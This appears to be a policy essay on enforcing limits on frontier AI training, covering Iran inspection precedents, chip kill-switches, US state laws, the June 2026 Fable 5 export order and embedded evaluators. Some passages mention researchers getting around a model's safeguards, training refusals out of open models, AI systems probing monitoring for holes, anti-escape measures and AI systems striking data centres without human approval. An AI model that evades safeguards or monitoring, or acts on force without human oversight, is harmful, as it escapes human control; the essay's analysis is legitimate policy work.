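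Just before the bombing, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the agency's board in November that blaming his country for the interruption of inspections reversed cause and effect, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

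The United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran in February 2026. Under a memorandum drafted in June, Iran would at least have diluted its uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), but the ceasefire collapsed in July. In October the American vice-president was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) describes the state of the programme. Iran's security chief still refuses to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The war had not ended by early December.

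Bombing destroyed plants that inspectors could have watched, and it left the uranium they used to measure in unknown places. Other governments may also have concluded from it that admitting inspectors does not protect them. The United States had already abandoned its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Suppose a state with *g* at 10 and *c* at 30 expects a 20% chance of losing 30 even if it complies, and thinks a successful violation would protect it from attack, as a nuclear weapon might. Complying is then worth −6, so the required *dr* rises from 25% to 40%.

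The best results came in Syria in 2013 and North Korea in 1994, when a threat of force came with an offer and the violator had something that inspectors could seal or ship away. Of the four violators, only Syria and Iran, the two without nuclear weapons, have been attacked. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The four cases probably make enforcement look worse than it is, though, because they leave out any state that feared the response and never cheated. The Soviet Union did eventually tear down the Krasnoyarsk radar after Washington refused to sign new arms agreements.

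### What could stop a training run in time

In the earlier warning-time example, a violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents took about 33 days to go from the 10^24 FLOP cap to 10^26 FLOP, and the staged dispute procedure could take 21 of those days. The table compares the available responses, with rough judgements of how fast each would work.

| Response | Time before it has an effect | Effect on a run already under way |
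|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Days, if the state admits the inspectors | None, unless inspectors may switch off the chips |
| Cutting off chips or markets | Months to years | None, because the chips already installed keep working |
| Broad economic sanctions | Years | None |
| Sabotage | Hours, after months or years of preparation | Delays it |
| Military force | Hours to days after the decision | Stops it at the sites attacked |
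| Resuming one's own development | Days to months | None, but it limits the violator's lead |

Daley wants graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending market access that the two countries had granted each other. These suit small breaches, like late reports or a cluster missing from the register, where the violator has little to gain and the response is not urgent. They would also do more harm the longer they lasted. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, the share held by a country that can neither buy nor make new ones halves in that time. This would affect China less each year as its own chip industry grows.

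Sanctions are slower still. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and the country agreed to limits in 2015. In between, Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

Sabotage is quick once prepared, and the attacker can deny it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A training run is in one way easier to restore than a centrifuge hall, because developers save snapshots of the model during training. An attack that disabled a fifth of the cluster would lengthen the training time from 33 days to 41.

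Military force could stop a proven violation, since a data centre with 100,000 chips is a large and fragile target. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. In September a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence first, and was widely criticised as reckless, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The purpose of those strikes would be to win the race rather than to enforce a treaty. If the Chinese government expected them even while complying with a limit, it would have less reason to comply.

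A government would presumably risk war with a nuclear power only if it feared something comparably bad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists as the first premise of such deterrence that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that no single threshold decides this, because it depends on the gap in capabilities. A violation that would give a lead of a few weeks might not seem worth a war, even if several such violations would add up to a decisive lead.

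The remaining response is for the injured state to resume its own work. Suppose it spends 21 days on the dispute and then starts an identical run on an identical cluster. It would finish 21 days behind the violator. If it had mothballed its chips and let its researchers go, it would be months behind. This is the most credible threat because carrying it out helps the injured state. But it also ends the limit, so it deters only a violator that values the limit or fears the race.

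### A model that someone has copied

Inspectors can watch a government cut up a missile, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Daley concludes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning".

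Stopping the run early does not fully solve this, because the violator can copy snapshots too. If the other parties shut the cluster down on day 20, about 61% of the 10^26 operations are already done. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could finish the rest in about four months, while the full run would take it 11 months.

Seizing chips would still reduce the violator's gain, since a state with the model and few chips can run only a few copies. Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would also make copying harder by giving data centres connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and by having guards search people for storage devices. Sending out a one-terabyte model over twenty years works out to about 13 kilobits a second, roughly the speed of an early 1990s modem. These measures are meant to stop an AI from escaping, and they would stop a cheating government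 only if the rival's guards did the searching.

### Building the response in beforehand

Governments that might hesitate to respond can agree in advance on a response that takes effect unless they stop it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included such a mechanism, called snapback. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Snapback avoided hesitation and vetoes, but Iran still did not let inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites.

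A technical alternative to bombing is a chip that works only while it receives regular coded messages from the rival government. The longer each message lasts, the more computing a violator can do after the rival stops sending them. If each message lasts a day, 100,000 chips could still perform 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the draft treaty's cap, compared with about an eighth of the cap if it lasts an hour.

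Plan A uses these messages and adds a physical threat. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the arrangement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. In the interview reported by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo explains that the deal would be dangerous without this threat, because the world would keep building chips during the slowdown. If the deal then failed, both sides would race with far more computing power than they had before. He wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails.

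Forethought quantifies this danger. Plan A's projections imply that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Its team estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By then, a response that took several days to start could come too late.

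Forethought doubts that the threat would hold, for three reasons. Reliably detecting a violation may take days, especially if the violator uses millions of AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. The violator might also have secretly disabled the switches, or might fly in troops to defend its data centres. Most importantly, the wronged state might choose not to carry out the threat. Just as a country refrains from a nuclear attack because its rival would retaliate, China would refrain from destroying American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

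Carrying out the threat could even leave China weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A's projection for 2040, China has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. But each country also keeps older chips in storage, safe from attack, and the American stockpile is ten times the size of China's. If the two countries destroyed each other's chips outside storage, the United States would have ten times China's computing power instead of less than twice. China might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the violator from rebuilding quickly. Forethought thinks the pressure not to destroy them would be overwhelming, and notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls that cost it much less.

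The size of the punishment helps Plan A, though. If a violation is worth 90 to a state and its whole AI industry is worth 300, the chance that a violation is both detected and punished (*dr*) has to be only 23% to deter it. With 90% detection, a 26% chance that the rival carries out the punishment would be enough. A threat that governments doubt might therefore work. But the punishment also harms the state that responds, so making it larger can make a response less likely.

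A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan raised the opposite danger, that a government would carry out the threat too readily. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might destroy everyone's computing power to come out ahead. Friedman complains that the plan treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states that would bargain over access, security guarantees and money. A host could also seize the machines, or refuse to let a foreign power bomb its territory. A third AI power would complicate the arrangement further. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, neither country could disable them all without the other.

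Some of these problems arise because the switch is joined to a bomb. The parties could instead allow a government to withhold messages from one suspect cluster for a few days, then from the whole site, and only later from the country. An owner who turned out to be innocent would lose a few million dollars a day on a cluster of 100,000 chips, but could restart them. Governments would be more willing to use such a switch, so the threat would be more credible. The switch would also be easier to abuse in a trade dispute, and Chinese officials who feared a remote switch in Nvidia's H20 would have to accept one in every chip.

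The alternative is to leave less for a violator to use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if countries scrapped their AI chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. It proposes keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, but acknowledges that this would give other countries less time to respond. Forethought leans towards a middle course, in which countries stop adding computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software. It concedes that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that the resulting models may be harder to understand.

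### Handing the response to AI systems

Forethought suggests that one way to make the threat believable is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. The chance of a response would then be close to 100%, because it would not depend on a president who might lose his nerve, and the delay could shrink from days to minutes.

False alarms make automatic strikes very dangerous. In the earlier example, about one innocent record a year still looked like a violation after two independent checks, so a system that bombed a site after every confirmed alarm would attack an innocent state about once a year. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. An automatic system would have no officer to make that judgment.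 The proposal also conflicts with the one military principle that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

An AI system could more safely take a short, reversible step, such as withholding the messages from one cluster for 24 hours while people examined the evidence. The parties could tolerate this even with one false alarm a year, provided that an attacker could not trigger the switch at will.

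AI systems might also enforce a limit by refusing to help break it. If AI does most of the research at a laboratory, a government that wants a forbidden training run needs its models to write the code and run the experiments. Scher and Thiergart cautioned that training the most capable models to refuse reliably may be very hard. Refusal would be most useful against a company or faction that lacks access to the weights. A government that holds the weights can train the refusal out, as researchers have done with many open models at little cost. But doing so would let more people into the secret and might leave traces in the logs, so the refusal could still make cheating slower and easier to detect.

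Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI systems share human values, Plan A would have governments give those systems control of the weapons and other tools that could wreck the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's example is an AI in charge of nuclear missiles that refuses a launch order from someone attempting a coup. The same AI could refuse to strike an innocent rival, which would reassure both countries. But it could also refuse a strike that its government considered lawful and necessary, and no current test could show either government how it would behave. This approach may be a good way to maintain an established agreement, but it cannot help start one.

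### Whether states need the threat of punishment

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in the 1990s that most of this worry is misplaced. Most states keep most of their treaties most of the time, and other states rarely punish violations. Governments sign agreements that serve their interests, officials get used to following them, and breaking them damages a country's standing. When a state does fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, or because the government cannot control what happens on its territory or needs more time. So the remedies are clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and persistent questioning. Sanctions are costly, and governments seldom agree to impose them.

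Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, China corrected a violation without facing sanctions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese factories had been using it to make insulating foam. China's government cracked down, and by 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply. Monitoring was enough because the government wanted the ban to work and had the police to enforce it against its own companies. An AI inspector that found an unreported cluster at a Chinese or American company might get the same result.

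George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that a good compliance record can simply mean that the treaties required little. States will comply without any threat if an agreement requires only small changes from what they would have done anyway, so their compliance is almost no evidence that they would keep harder agreements. The more an agreement changes behaviour, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be. In the deterrence formula, an easy agreement has a small *g*. With *g* at 1 and *c* at 30, a 3% chance of detection and punishment is enough, which almost any treaty can provide. With *g* at 90 and the same *c*, the chance has to be 75%.

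Both arguments fit some of the evidence. The INF Treaty required sacrifice, since the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and it held for about two decades without any punishment. But each side knew that the other could resume building missiles, and by the time Russia broke the treaty, it valued the missiles more than the treaty's limits. The ozone treaty also changed a whole industry, but companies had substitutes for the banned gases, and the treaty provided for trade restrictions against countries that didn't join.

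Governments would probably keep promises to report AI incidents or to stop companies from helping terrorists make weapons, even without enforcement. A cap far below the frontier is harder to enforce, because the leading state gives up something it badly wants and could gain a great deal by secretly exceeding the cap. A cap can also become harder to enforce over time. If it is set above anything companies plan to train for two years, perfect compliance in those years is weak evidence that it will hold in the third, when companies want to exceed it. Governments that want to know whether a limit is enforceable should therefore look at what happens when it first stops a leading company from doing something profitable.

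## Enforcing limits on companies within one country

A government has far more ways to enforce a limit on its own companies than on another state. It can fine a company that breaks the limit, withdraw its licence, get a court order, seize its chips or prosecute its managers, all without risking a war. An AI inspector that a rival state would refuse could therefore work domestically without any technical improvement.

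A government can inspect a company more easily than a foreign state. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business owner turns them away. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A law could allow random inspections of AI laboratories on the same terms. The government could also choose the chips and model for an AI inspector on its own, instead of negotiating over hardware that both sides trust.

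Disputes are also easier to settle within one country. An accused company already knows its own secrets, so a judge can examine the flagged records in private with lawyers from both sides. Between states, explaining a verdict may give a rival the secret that the inspector was protecting.

Punishment is also more likely within one country. In the earlier example, where a violation was worth 90 and punishment meant a loss of 30, the combined chance of detection and punishment had to be at least 75% to deter violations. An inspector that caught 90% of violations would be good enough if the government punished 95% of those caught, since 0.9 × 0.95 is about 86%. A government might still be lenient with a company it relies on for economic growth or military technology.

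### Three state laws without a cap

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the main American rules come from three states. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The other two states' rules are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

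| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
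| Cap on development | None | None | None |

The main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The 10^26 figure only determines who has to comply, so a company could train a model with a hundred times as much compute without breaking any of the three laws.

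All three states can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, so the promises in that framework are the closest thing to a limit. A developer that promised to stop training at some level of capability and then carried on would be breaking the law. But it could also rewrite the promise, and New York and Illinois require only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

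The fines are small. New York originally set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and about 0.1% of the price of the $3.1 billion cluster in earlier examples. If the fine were the only penalty, a company that expected to gain $50 million by ignoring its framework would do so even if it were certain to get caught. The risk of losing customers and worrying investors may deter it more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, so the law could also become stricter.

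The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees the Illinois audits as part of a shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders checking them. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The audit report must say whether the company has substantially complied and explain any important deviations. The company must then publish the report within 30 days, with its secrets redacted.

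Even the attorney general has a right only to a redacted copy. Illinois has therefore accepted part of the reasoning behind an AI inspector, that an authority doesn't have to read the secrets itself and can rely on the findings of someone who has. But the auditor comes only once a year, and in a year a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete eleven training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### The order that took two models offline

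The most forceful American action against a frontier model so far used none of these laws. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model with exceptional hacking skills, and added safeguards to prevent misuse. Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of them. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

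According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

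Mowshowitz (2026), in his newsletter *AI #173*, called this a White House pause of AI deployment. The order covered access to two models, left Anthropic's other models available, and did not forbid any training runs, so it did not pause development.

The Commerce Department relied on its power to control exports. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the department can impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

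It is doubtful that the department had this power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The export rules also cover the release of technology, but a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on the answers if it collected enough of them. A company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. Tech Policy Press still described the authority as unsettled even after the government began to relax its restrictions.

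On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

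The order took effect a day after Jassy's call, whereas the staged procedure for disputes between states takes 21 days. But the evidence behind the order looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, and that every model the company tested could write the one demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result. It also says that the government had given it only verbal evidence when the order arrived. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

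### Who should be able to block a model

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, its chief executive, Amodei, proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. If private organisations did the testing, the government would authorise and inspect them.

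Congress could instead let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge applying that test would probably have rejected the June order. The test would shield companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could also let a dangerous project continue. A model halfway through training may be months from causing any harm, and by the time the danger is imminent, the company may have finished and copied it. Amodei's proposal does not include a cap, which would be much easier to enforce in court because the government would have to prove only that the company exceeded a number.

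### Evaluators with badges and laptops

In September, alongside his call to slow AI development, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. Huamani and Chan reported that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the evaluators would check that staff follow safety procedures and would report incidents. Their role would be close to that of the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and it could reveal far more than a yearly audit because someone who works in the building hears about an experiment when it starts.

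The promise is voluntary, however, and the company stays in control because it can cancel an evaluator's badge. An evaluator without legal powers also can't stop a training run or compel anyone to answer questions. Public reports don't make clear how far either company has carried out its promise. A company could make its promise firmer by writing it into its published framework, because California could then probably fine the company for breaking it.

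Some critics see self-interest in the plan, including the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Embedded evaluators alone would not concentrate power in this way, but a limit designed by the leading companies might. They could set safety requirements that only they could afford, or stop others from releasing models that anyone can download. Unlike a legislature, they would not have to listen to smaller companies and the public when setting such rules.

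### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for rival companies to agree on a limit. A company may slow down on its own, and OpenAI said in August that it would do so with its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. But if several companies agreed to release models less often or to cap their training runs, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Executives who make such agreements can face prison, and anyone harmed can sue for three times their losses.

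AI companies that agree with each other to slow down for the sake of safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that the society should take this argument to Congress. AI companies would be making a similar argument. They could argue that their case is different, and a court might agree, but they can't count on it.

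Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. Shared technical standards also carry fairly little antitrust risk. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for example, are drafting a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures, which doesn't restrict what anyone may build. A shared speed limit on AI progress poses a harder antitrust problem, and Amodei wants the government to help coordinate it.

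Companies may lawfully join in asking the government for a limit that binds them all, and once it is law, they are complying with the law rather than with an agreement among themselves. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, already protects some agreements that companies make at the government's request and under its supervision. Federal officials used it during the Covid pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.

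### What an AI inspector could add at home

An auditor who reads Anthropic's training methods in March will still remember them when she reads OpenAI's in May, even if the companies forbid notes, as Illinois allows. A sealed AI inspector could avoid this problem, because each company could have its own copy, which the operators would erase afterwards. The same program could also check every company every week against the same rules.

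Each company wants to know that its rivals are slowing down too, but exchanging details of their plans could violate antitrust law. A regulator could help by running an AI inspector at every company and publishing only whether each was keeping to the limit. No company would learn what another was building or when it planned to release it.

The inspector would also raise false alarms. If it checked 10,000 records a year at each of five companies and wrongly flagged 1%, it would raise about 500 a year. But a domestic regulator could usually resolve one by asking the company for an explanation, and a mistake would take up some staff time and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Fable 5. After the June order, it trained a new classifier, an AI system that screens users' requests, to block the method Amazon had found. The classifier stops that method more than 99%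 of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

These AI classifiers enforce rules on a very large scale, and government researchers have tested them. But companies use them to monitor customers, and it would be harder for a regulator to use one to monitor a company. No regulator appears to have tried this with a frontier developer. Illinois offers an early opportunity because its law does not forbid auditors from using AI tools, although a human lead auditor must sign the report.

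The models best able to follow frontier code come from the companies that the auditor would inspect, which would create a conflict of interest. An auditor who used Claude to inspect Anthropic would have to worry that Anthropic had trained it to overlook certain things, and OpenAI would object to Claude reading its secrets. This is a milder version of the distrust between the United States and China. A regulator could reduce the problem by using several models from different makers, or by adapting an open model itself.

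### What home enforcement could prove abroad

A foreign government has to worry about companies that break a limit on their own and companies that break it with their government's help. Domestic enforcement can reassure it only about the first kind. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an American company is cheating alone and a 10% chance that one is cheating with the US government's support. American inspectors, who catch 95% of violations, report none. If the US government would report a company acting alone but hide a project it supported, the chance that a company is cheating alone falls to about 0.6%, while the chance of a state-supported project rises slightly, to about 11%, because the inspectors would report no violations if such a project existed.

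The state laws would not cover a secret federal laboratory either. New York and Illinois exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and Illinois defines a developer as a nongovernmental organisation or person.

The June order showed that Washington can, within hours, switch off a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". But the order is poor evidence that Washington would restrain its own side. It shut out foreigners, and the government restored access first to American companies and agencies. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its future models. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted the capability for itself.

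Scientists abroad could measure the banned gas CFC-11 in the atmosphere and see that emissions had fallen, which made China's crackdown more convincing. No such measurement exists for banned AI research, so a foreign government would need some access to the enforcement system itself. It could watch red teams test the domestic inspector, or choose at random which tamper-evident records the inspector examined. A court case in which Washington publicly forced a leading American company to delete a valuable model for exceeding a cap could also help, because a government that secretly wanted to win the race would be reluctant to do that.
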